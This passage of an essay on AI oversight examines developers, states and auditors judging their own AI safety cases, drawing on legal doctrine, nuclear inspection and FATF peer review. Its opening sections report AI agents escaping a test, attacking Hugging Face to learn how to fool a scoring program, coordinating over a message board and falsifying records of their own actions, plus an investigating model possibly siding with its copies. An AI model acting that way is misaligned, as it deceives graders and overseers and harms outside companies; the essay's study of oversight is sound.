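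OpenAI judged its own case on 27 June, when its staff had evidence that agents were breaking the conditions of a test and decided that the test could continue. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Self-interest does not easily explain the decision, however, because OpenAI had nothing to gain from an attack on another company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about the message board or realize how much it mattered. If so, a poor flow of information was to blame, and an outside monitor who received the same alert might have made the same mistake, although an outsider would have had no test results to wait for.

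OpenAI's account included other unflattering details that a company wanting only to protect its image would probably have left out. The company reported that agents had also broken into part of its own infrastructure. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, which may have taught them to behave as they did in July.

### What the outside investigators added

The outside investigators changed the explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Early accounts, such as one by Fortune (2026), described agents searching Hugging Face for the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had worked out days earlier how to produce the answers. They mistakenly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have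 attacked mainly to learn how the program worked so that they could fool it.

This matters because a model that steals answers spoils one test, while a model that studies how to deceive the examiner casts doubt on other tests too. In its own account, published the same day, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a main cause of the behaviour. It also describes agents that kept attacking after they had the answers because of what they believed about the scoring. The two accounts share most of their facts, but OpenAI's emphasis makes the behaviour sound more ordinary.

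METR and Redwood also found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications of this kind.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out the gaps, it provided nearly 1,200 records from a broader search, some of them already in the first set. The investigators then substantially revised their report. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more records, but the revision shows how much the company's choice of evidence could have shaped an independent finding.

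OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about how the agents behaved. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. OpenAI had set 26 June as the first date the investigators would cover, a month after its staff first saw the message board. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although METR said it had mentioned every important removal. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. METR acknowledged that these concerns had affected judgment calls about the wording and the removals, but it stood by its conclusions.

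The outside investigators had no stake in excusing OpenAI, but they had to rely on a model to assess the conduct of other copies of itself. They had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive act was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

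### Incidents that companies found late

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Meta later disclosed a similar incident. Nobody had noticed the Anthropic break-ins at the time, so the long delay in disclosing them is evidence of poor monitoring more than of concealment. But a company that profits from finishing its tests has less reason to look hard for such failures than the people who might be attacked.

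Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs an AI governance organization, and the article supports a bill in Congress that would license independent organizations to verify companies' safety work. Their argument fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in itself and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so part of the story would have come out anyway, whereas Anthropic's three incidents might have stayed unknown if the company had not disclosed them.

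METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Outsiders can't calculate an incident rate from that number because they don't know how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models involved and their training data. OpenAI did not give METR the training data or the main model behind the July attack. It had also locked its own researchers out of that model.

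## Do the leading AI states judge their own case?

A national institute seems a better judge than the developer or an outsider the developer invites, because a government can order a company to hand over the kind of evidence that METR had to ask OpenAI for. But governments also want their companies to win customers, supply the armed forces and stay ahead of foreign rivals. How far a state judges its own case depends on what it gains when a model succeeds and which of its officials assess the model.

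### The United States

The American government is open about its interest. Its AI strategy of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA database of AI policies, 2025). The government is also a customer and an investor. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and a month later the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

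The federal body that tests AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the center to test models for security risks, but also to help protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. The center therefore tests the models of companies whose interests it also defends against foreign governments.

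In September 2025 the center published an evaluation that found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trailed American models in performance, cost and security. Lutnick presented this as proof that American AI dominates. The finding may well be correct, but a Chinese reader has little more reason to trust it than to trust a company's test of a competitor's product.

The center has been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In November 2026 two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of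 its British counterpart's. Some think that working closer to the president could bring it money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften or hold back findings that embarrass the industry. Outsiders can't check which is happening while the results stay unpublished.

A small institute also has to rely on outside expertise. CAISSI worked with the company Scale AI on 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model helps with work that could be harmless or dangerous. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dangerous. That result is unfavorable to the industry, but Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. An arbitrator with a comparable financial tie to a party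 would have to disclose it.

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their release. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready but did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. The 28 organizations that signed ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

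The signatories accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret. They objected that the government would get priority access to powerful models, and the power to restrict everyone else's access, under rules that only the largest companies had seen. They feared that this would favor those companies over smaller ones and lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it supervises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise warns against relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A secret framework could not meet the standard that the European Court of Justice set for football's governing bodies, which had to publish their criteria before using them.

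### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems
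- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories think it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but they did not ask Congress to do so.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

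The auditor clause is the part of the accord most relevant to the rule against judging one's own case. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clause, under which companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The companies decide what these measures are intended to do. If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and the monitoring does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended without anyone having asked whether half is enough.

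Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so the clause leaves the choice of auditor to the company. A company that chooses and pays its auditor is in much the same position as the Gujarat factories under the old system. The companies' meetings also resemble those of the coal producers, who wrote limits for their own industry. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings might raise antitrust problems and mention that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

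Still, an auditor who checks internal controls could find faults like those that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face, and a company that had promised nothing might never have hired such an auditor. The clause helps reveal whether staff follow the company's rules, but it gives no outsider a say in whether those rules are strict enough.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" hold a first board committee review by that same date. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work before the company has settled its minimum standards.

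The same meeting shows how closely the government and the companies work together. The White House said that both had repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries relevant to encryption were not an immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may be right, but those reassuring the public were officials who want American AI to lead and the companies whose discoveries had caused the worry.

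The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has a stated interest in the result. Trump gave it the job of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It must also write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. One of them, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in AI companies. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which Crowell & Moring list among the regulators investigating alleged harms from AI.

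The government could also be biased against a company. The third official, Emil Michael, is the Defense Department's chief technology officer. In early 2026 that department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the Force criticized Anthropic's safety work, a fair-minded observer might wonder whether the dispute had influenced the criticism.

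### China

China's government aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it gives its companies less freedom to judge their own products. Rules in force since August 2023 cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A company must assess the service's security, or hire someone else to do it, and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech. Officials then examine the application and can test the service. The company cannot offer the service to the public until they accept it. The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

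A technical standard sets out what the company must test. For example, the company must have a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it is asked. This gives the company less freedom to choose a convenient threshold than the American arrangements do.

The Chinese state nevertheless has its own interest in these decisions. Many of the forbidden answers are political, including anything that might encourage people to overthrow the state. When officials decide whether a chatbot may criticize the ruling party, they are judging criticism of the authority they work for. That gives them reason to be strict about such answers, so foreigners can infer little from this about how strict they will be with a model that can break into power stations. The rules also don't cover services that a company doesn't provide to the public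 in China, so they do little to protect people abroad.

The regulator also has an interest through ownership. In 2021 a firm part-owned by a fund under its control bought 1 per cent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops AI models, and gained a seat on the subsidiary's board. The stake probably matters more for control than for profit, but it is still a financial interest, like Lord Cottenham's shares.

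### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres, the use of OpenAI's models in public services and closer work with the Institute. The department was therefore seeking investment and services from a company whose models the Institute tests.

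The Institute's limited role makes this less serious. It has said that it is not a regulator and does not declare any system safe. It has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it is closer to the impartial witness Hobbes wanted than to a judge. But it has to stay on good terms with the companies, because they decide whether it can test their models before release.

The European Union's position differs because most frontier developers it supervises are American. A European official has less reason than an American one to protect OpenAI, but may want to help a European competitor such as France's Mistral. France, Germany and Italy showed this interest in November 2023, when they opposed binding rules in the AI Act for the most capable models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. The European Commission has also announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest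 in AI, and its AI Office has units that promote the industry as well as units that enforce the Act.

American pressure also gives the Commission an interest in leniency. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American companies. If the Commission fined OpenAI, people could suspect it of helping Mistral, and if it let OpenAI off, of fearing tariffs. These interests do not reliably cancel out, since one may matter more in a particular case.

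The Union has a remedy that the American and British arrangements lack. A company that the Commission fines under the AI Act can appeal to the Union's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But the right to appeal protects companies from overly strict decisions far better than it protects the public from lenient ones. A private citizen who thinks the Commission should have withdrawn a model would find it very hard to get a hearing, because European law usually requires people to show that a decision concerns them individually.

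### What states leave out of AI law

States have reserved the most sensitive uses of AI for their own judgment. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. The convention requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but Article 3 limits this in three ways:

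- A party does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law.
- National defence falls outside the convention altogether.
- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, must follow the convention's rules. For other private companies, each government may apply those rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

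The third limit was a compromise. During the negotiations, the United States and some others wanted to leave private companies out, while the European side wanted to include them. A government therefore can't ignore the risks from its companies, but it decides which measures are appropriate. The convention's conference of the parties can discuss that decision but not replace it.

The security exclusion is looser than a strict self-judging clause, because the text does not expressly make the government's opinion final. But the text provides no court to review that opinion, and parties settle disputes with each other through negotiation or another peaceful method they choose.

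The EU AI Act has a narrower exclusion, in Article 2(3), for systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model sold to both hospitals and an army remains within the Act, but a version built specially for the army falls outside it, even if that version could cause more harm. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the Commission could not simply have claimed this power.

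Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. A government that published exactly how its models detect cyberattacks would help attackers avoid detection. But a court or a legislative committee can examine secret evidence in private, so the department that uses a system need not be its only judge. The exclusions protect secrets, but they also let the government that wants to use a system decide whether it is safe enough.

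### Talks and panels

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

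The dialogue has two members, and the announcements did not give it inspectors or the power to decide disputes. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company, the channel could help the two governments quickly establish that nobody had ordered the attack. Each government would still judge whether its own companies had been careless. Other countries have no seat in the dialogue, even if an American or Chinese model causes damage on their territory.

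The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership but even less connection to enforcement. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, so no leading state or company can fill it with its own people. The panel reviews published research on the risks and benefits of AI and writes an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

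The panel can't demand access to a model, investigate an incident or tell a government what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel answers part of the objection to self-assessment by providing impartial facts. But developers control most of the evidence about their newest models, so the panel will often have to rely on what the companies publish.

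### How nuclear inspection divides states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the inspectors that AI institutions lack. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must put all their peaceful nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. Inspectors measure the material, check the records and install cameras and seals, so that a government can't secretly divert uranium or plutonium to a bomb. The inspectors work for the agency, although a state may object to a particular inspector.

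The treaty does not impose this duty on the five states it recognizes as nuclear-armed. Each has signed a voluntary agreement under which it lists facilities that the agency may inspect, and the agency chooses from the list. In 1967 US President Lyndon Johnson promised to open all American nuclear facilities to inspection except those with "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which facilities those are. Johnson wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

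Both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states sit on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The outgoing Board chooses some members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and in practice all five nuclear-armed states keep a place. If the Board finds a violation, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, where the same five have vetoes. These five therefore help judge whether other states have met duties that they do not have themselves.

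The arrangement has some logic. Safeguards exist to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspecting a civilian reactor in a country that already has thousands of warheads does little to help. Non-nuclear states also hold most of the seats on the Board and benefit when inspectors reassure them about their neighbours.

That logic does not carry over to frontier AI, because much of the danger comes from the most advanced models, and nearly all the companies that build them are in a few states. An AI agency that exempted the leading states would mainly examine the countries with the least to inspect. Its task would also be technically harder than the IAEA's. The IAEA can weigh plutonium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that evaluations often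 fail to measure what assessors want them to.

### Must those who bear responsibility decide?

Countries outside the leading group object that others are deciding how much risk they must accept. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the major AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. China has supported calls to give all countries an equal say, although it has also proposed a new world AI organization headquartered in Shanghai. India has made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons since the 1960s. It refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

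The leading states can reply that responsibility and authority should go together. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international attempts at centralized control of AI. The argument for this position might run as follows:

1. The state where a developer works is the one best able to search its offices, compel its staff to testify and stop it from training a model.
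2. That state must answer to its citizens if it fails to prevent a disaster or gives up a valuable technology for no good reason.
3. Foreign governments could block a useful model at no cost to themselves, or use an inspection to steal its secrets.

Conclusion: the leading states should decide how much risk their companies may take.

The first premise is largely true, although a state without frontier developers can still ban a model from its market. The third premise describes a real danger, which would be greater if inspectors came from rival governments than from an international agency.

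The argument fails mainly at the second premise, because a leading state answers to only some of the people its decision affects. Kenyans, for example, can't punish an American president for a disaster in Kenya the way American voters can for one in the United States. The great powers' argument for their veto in 1945 had a similar weakness.

A state can also be responsible for stopping a dangerous model without having the authority to declare it safe. Canada, for example, kept control of the Trail smelter while a tribunal set its pollution limits.

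## When is judging one's own case acceptable?

The Trail tribunal spent years on a single smelter. Few disputes justify that much time, and legal systems often let someone with a stake in the outcome decide. Members of the US Congress set their own pay, and American judges hear lawsuits about judges' salaries. If these arrangements are sensible, a developer that judges its own model may be easier to defend than the maxim suggests.

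### Vermeule's case against a strict rule

*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Vermeule argues that impartiality is one of several goods an institution needs, and that more of it can mean less of the others. So a critic who shows that a body judges its own case must also show that the conflict is avoidable and that avoiding it would do more good than harm.

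Some conflicts are unavoidable because someone must have the last word. A legislature that decides the limits of its own power judges its own case, but so does a supreme court that takes over the job. Other conflicts are avoidable in theory but perhaps not in practice. Legislators in many American states draw their own electoral districts. Reformers want independent commissions to draw them, but politicians create the commissions and can choose compliant members or remove difficult ones. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the head of one such commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. But the state's supreme court reinstated her within weeks, so the commission's independence had some protection.

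Even where an impartial judge could be found, hiring one may be too expensive. In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call the lines on their own side of the net because referees for every match would cost too much. An impartial judge may also know less. Legislators know their districts better than a commission does. When a party asks a federal judge to withdraw, she usually rules on the request herself, partly because a colleague would first have to learn the case.

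The main concern when the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 debated the pay of Congress was Congress's independence. Madison thought it "indecent" for legislators to take public money for themselves. But Alexander Hamilton warned that the states would become legislators' masters if state governments paid them. The delegates decided that Congress should set its own pay by law. The delegate Roger Sherman expected public pressure to keep the pay too low.

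Vermeule's last consideration is readiness to act, which Hamilton called energy. Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, who might be the president's own allies, because a quick offer of pardon could end a rebellion before Congress had time to meet.

Lawmakers can also let an interested body decide but limit the damage with what Vermeule calls a substitute protection. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but Madison persuaded the Convention to require a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not expel its opponents.

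Vermeule shows that the maxim alone cannot settle how to design an institution. But his examples differ from AI in two ways. The Philadelphia delegates weighed the risks before they gave Congress power over its own pay, whereas developers judge their own models mainly because nobody has given the job to anyone else. In his tennis example, each player makes some of the calls, so a player who cheats can expect the opponent to cheat back. The public does not judge AI models, so it cannot retaliate in the same way. Vermeule adds that players become less honest towards the end of a match, when they have less to lose from retaliation. A developer that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals may also feel that it has less to lose.

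### When the interested party is the victim

In *Many Men Are Good Judges in Their Own Case* (2015), the political theorist Jennifer Page examines the maxim through restorative justice, in which crime victims and offenders help decide how the offender should make amends. Locke wanted an impartial state to punish crimes because he thought injured people would go too far. Page questions whether the value of impartiality justifies leaving victims without a say.

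Her question is a useful corrective, because people with a stake often know things that a neutral judge does not. A victim can explain how an injury has affected them, and not every victim wants revenge. For AI, though, this supports giving a say to the people a model might harm. The developer is more like the offender. Restorative justice includes offenders too, but it does not let them set the terms alone.

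### Agencies that investigate and decide

Many American agencies investigate a business, bring charges against it and then decide whether the charges are true. The leading case on this practice, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), involved a body much like the College of Physicians that prosecuted Thomas Bonham. Wisconsin's medical board, made up of practising physicians, investigated whether Duane Larkin, who performed abortions in Milwaukee, had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor perform abortions and split fees with other people. It then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation.

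The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It presumed that officials are honest and saw no reason why the board could not change its mind after hearing Larkin's side. It pointed out that judges issue arrest warrants and later preside at the trials. Larkin could still have won by showing that the particular facts made the risk of unfairness "intolerably high". According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, this has been the accepted view of federal agencies for decades.

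The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Withrow* gives little help to a developer that tests a model and then rules on the results. The Court treated a judge's financial interest as a separate matter, in which the probability of bias is too high to tolerate. Two years earlier, it had disqualified an Alabama board of self-employed optometrists who stood to gain customers by revoking the licences of optometrists employed by a company. The Court also noted that reviewing one's own earlier decision raises a different problem. Anthropic did this in 2024 when it decided that its own breaches of its policy had been minor.

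Wisconsin had also limited the board's licence suspensions to three months at a time and two in a row, and a court could review them. Revoking a licence required a separate legal action. After the lower court ruled, the board began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it. Barnett (2020) argues that the executive branch can solve much of the problem by imposing this kind of separation on itself. A developer could do the same, but its decision-makers would still work for a company that profits from the release.

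The Court has since found an unacceptable risk of bias where no money was involved. The Federalist Society's *Williams v. Pennsylvania* discusses a 2016 case in which the state's chief justice had helped decide a death-row prisoner's appeal. Years earlier, as district attorney, he had approved seeking the death penalty against that prisoner. The commentary argues that courts disqualified judges with a financial interest because the interest was likely to bias them, so courts should treat other equally strong influences the same way.

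### Necessity

Developers can argue that nobody else can judge their models. They have the models, the computing power and the engineers who know how to bring out a model's full abilities. In legal terms this is a plea of necessity, the exception that allowed Lord Cottenham to sign the order in *Dimes*.

The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the same exception in *United States v. Will* (1980). Several federal judges had sued over pay rises that Congress had cancelled, and every federal judge had an interest in the outcome. The Court held that judges could hear the case because no judge without an interest was available to replace them. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes an earlier court's summary of the principle: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The Court then ruled for the judges on two of the four years in dispute and against them on the other two.

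The U.S. Supreme Court confined the exception to cases that could not otherwise be heard, as distinct from cases in which another judge is available. Two judges of the High Court of Australia explained, in a passage the Court later quoted, that the exception stops the rules of fairness from frustrating a statute that requires a tribunal to act. In the same case, Justice Deane added that the exception applies only as far as necessity justifies and should not cause substantial injustice.

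Courts have to work with the judges available, but governments can add more. Several American states have panels of administrative judges who do not belong to the agencies whose cases they hear. A government that could create a competent body to judge AI models but doesn't has at best a temporary excuse for leaving the job to developers. A developer that refuses to let outsiders see its models has an even weaker excuse for judging them itself, because it created the necessity.

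Vermeule doubts that the exception was justified even in the salary cases. He suggests that if nobody impartial can hear a case, perhaps nobody should hear it. This would be harsh on a litigant who has no other court, but it suits the release of an AI model fairly well. No statute requires a developer to release a model, and if nobody is competent to approve it, the model can stay on the company's servers. Customers would lose its benefits, perhaps including medical advances, but that loss does not make the developer a suitable judge. Necessity therefore justifies a developer's decision to stop far more easily than its decision to go ahead.

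The argument from skill is harder to answer than the argument from access, because the developer controls access. Suppose twenty dangerous models come up for assessment, and the developers' experts would recognize eighteen of them while less skilled outsiders would recognize fourteen. If commercial pressure leads the developers to explain away six of their eighteen, they catch twelve, fewer than the outsiders. If they explain away only two, they catch sixteen, more than the outsiders, who may also hold back more harmless models by mistake. Nobody knows the true figures. But the developers' experts could present their evidence to an outside decision-maker, as engineers testify in court, so the public could benefit from most of their skill without letting their employer make the final decision.

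The table applies these limits to the nine decisions in a release.

| Decision | Does necessity still cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Choosing the risks | No. Outsiders can do this without seeing the model, and the EU code already fixes four risks. |
| 2. Setting the threshold | No. The developer can advise on what is measurable, but others can decide how much danger to accept. |
| 3. Designing the test | In part. Outsiders need the developer's knowledge of the model, but not its approval of the final design. |
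| 4. Running the test | In part. It covers early tests during training, and later ones that no outsider is yet equipped to run. |
| 5. Judging whether the model has crossed the threshold | Only as a provisional finding, until someone else can examine the evidence. |
| 6. Judging the safeguards | Only provisionally, though the developer may make urgent repairs. |
| 7. Releasing the model | No, but it covers holding a model back or withdrawing it. |
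| 8. Reporting | In part. Only the developer can supply some of the facts, but others can check what it leaves out. |
| 9. Amending the framework | No, except to tighten it in an emergency. |

The provisional findings depend on how soon outsiders can take over the work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that some outsiders could already take over part of it.

### Secrecy

Some test results are dangerous in themselves. A full record of how a model helped volunteers plan the production of a pathogen could help a terrorist do the same. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could run it without safeguards. Every outsider with access is another person who might leak such material or handle it carelessly.

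This is a good reason to limit the number of outsiders, but it seldom justifies excluding all of them. If 400 employees can already see the material, admitting four assessors increases the number by 1 per cent. The assessors can work on the company's premises and computers, so nothing leaves the building. The danger also depends on who the assessors are, so a developer could reasonably refuse someone who works for a hostile intelligence service. States have a similar right to object to particular nuclear inspectors.

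Wisconsin's medical board closed its investigative hearings to the public, but Larkin and his lawyer could attend. An AI assessment could likewise exclude the public but admit someone whose job is to protect the public. Secrecy increases the need for such a person, because outside researchers can't criticize evidence that a company hasn't published. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it may have to obtain an outside review if it leaves too much out of a published Risk Report.

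The defence is stronger between rival states. A government may refuse to show foreigners how its military models work, and an assessor from its own side would do little to reassure its rivals.

### Speed

Hamilton wrote of the pardon power that losing "a week, a day, an hour" could sometimes be fatal. An engineer who sees AI agents escaping from a test at night can't wait for a committee to meet, so she needs the power to stop the test herself. But the need to act quickly gave OpenAI's staff no reason to let the test continue when they received the alert of 27 June.

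A release is rarely that urgent. Companies plan releases well in advance, so an outside review can run alongside the company's own work. An exception might arise if attackers were using a model to find flaws in hospital computers, and a developer had a new model that could help the hospitals fix those flaws. A two-month review could then do more harm than good. The developer could give the hospitals access for a fixed period, with an outside review required before anyone else received the model. This emergency power would expire, like the Wisconsin board's power to suspend a licence.

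Developers also worry about falling behind a less careful competitor while they wait for review. Requiring review of every developer in a country would remove much of this worry about domestic competitors, but it would not bind companies abroad. Even so, Anthropic's postponement of its next model suggests that delay is not always ruinous, although a company that chooses its own delay can pick a convenient time.

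### Nobody is disinterested

A developer might accept that it is biased but doubt that anyone else would be a better judge. Rivals want to hold back the leader. States without frontier developers may want to slow the technology down or obtain it. Evaluators depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, and may hope to work for them. James Landis, who helped build the American regulatory agencies of the 1930s, made a similar argument in defense of agencies that judged their own cases. He thought the courts were no more neutral, because judges read opinions they had formed in an earlier era into new laws.

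The argument is a good objection to anyone who expects an AI regulator to be perfectly neutral, but it gives no reason to prefer the developer as judge. If everyone has a stake, the choice has to depend on how large each stake is and whether someone can reduce it. In the salary case, every available judge had the same kind of interest, so replacing one with another would have achieved nothing. Suppose instead that a developer expects to earn $10 billion from a model, and an evaluator earns $2 million for assessing it. The evaluator may fear losing the next contract, but a public fund, rather than the developer, could choose and pay it, as the central fund paid the auditors in Gujarat. Removing the developer's interest would mean taking away its profit from the model.

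Rivals and excluded states are harder to classify. Both may have useful evidence, and excluded states also have people to protect, but both have interests that make them more like parties than judges. They could submit objections for someone else to decide.

Another possibility is to let several interested groups decide together and hope that their biases cancel out. Madison relied on this idea in his defence of the Constitution, where one branch of government checks another. Vermeule thinks this argument fails because nothing guarantees that the struggle between the branches will produce good decisions. The biases of competing AI developers might not cancel out either, since they could all favour the same lenient threshold.

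Requiring broad agreement before a release would guard against that if those who had to agree included people the model could harm. But it would also let one group block a safe model for selfish reasons. Gouverneur Morris raised the same objection to Madison's two-thirds rule in 1787, warning that a few members might keep someone in Congress who ought to be expelled. The other delegates accepted that risk. An occasional unjustified delay also seems acceptable for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but the same risk would not be justified for a model that could do nothing worse than give the wrong train times.

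## Can states or companies review one another instead?

Parties that all have a stake can also assess one another against a shared standard, a practice called mutual evaluation or peer review. No party rules on its own conduct, and nobody has to find a judge with no interests. Governments have reviewed each other for decades on subjects from money laundering to nuclear reactors, and their record gives some idea of what AI companies and states could expect.

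### How the Financial Action Task Force works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) runs one of the most demanding of these reviews. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members, nearly all of them governments. Regional bodies apply the same standard to most other countries. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process that takes up to 18 months:

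1. The standard. FATF publishes 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws and powers a country needs, and 11 outcomes that those laws should achieve, such as convicting people who launder money.
2. The assessors. FATF's president appoints a team of usually five or six experts, mostly from other members. The country under review has no say in the choice.
3. The paperwork. The country sends in its laws and evidence that they work. It has to prove that it complies.
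4. The visit. The team spends about three weeks in the country and can question bankers without a government official in the room.
5. The ratings. The assessors give each Recommendation one of four grades, from compliant to non-compliant, and each outcome one of four, from high to low.
6. The drafts. The country and a few outside reviewers comment, but the assessors decide which grades to propose.
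7. The plenary. The members meet to adopt the report. They can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and the country under review has no vote.
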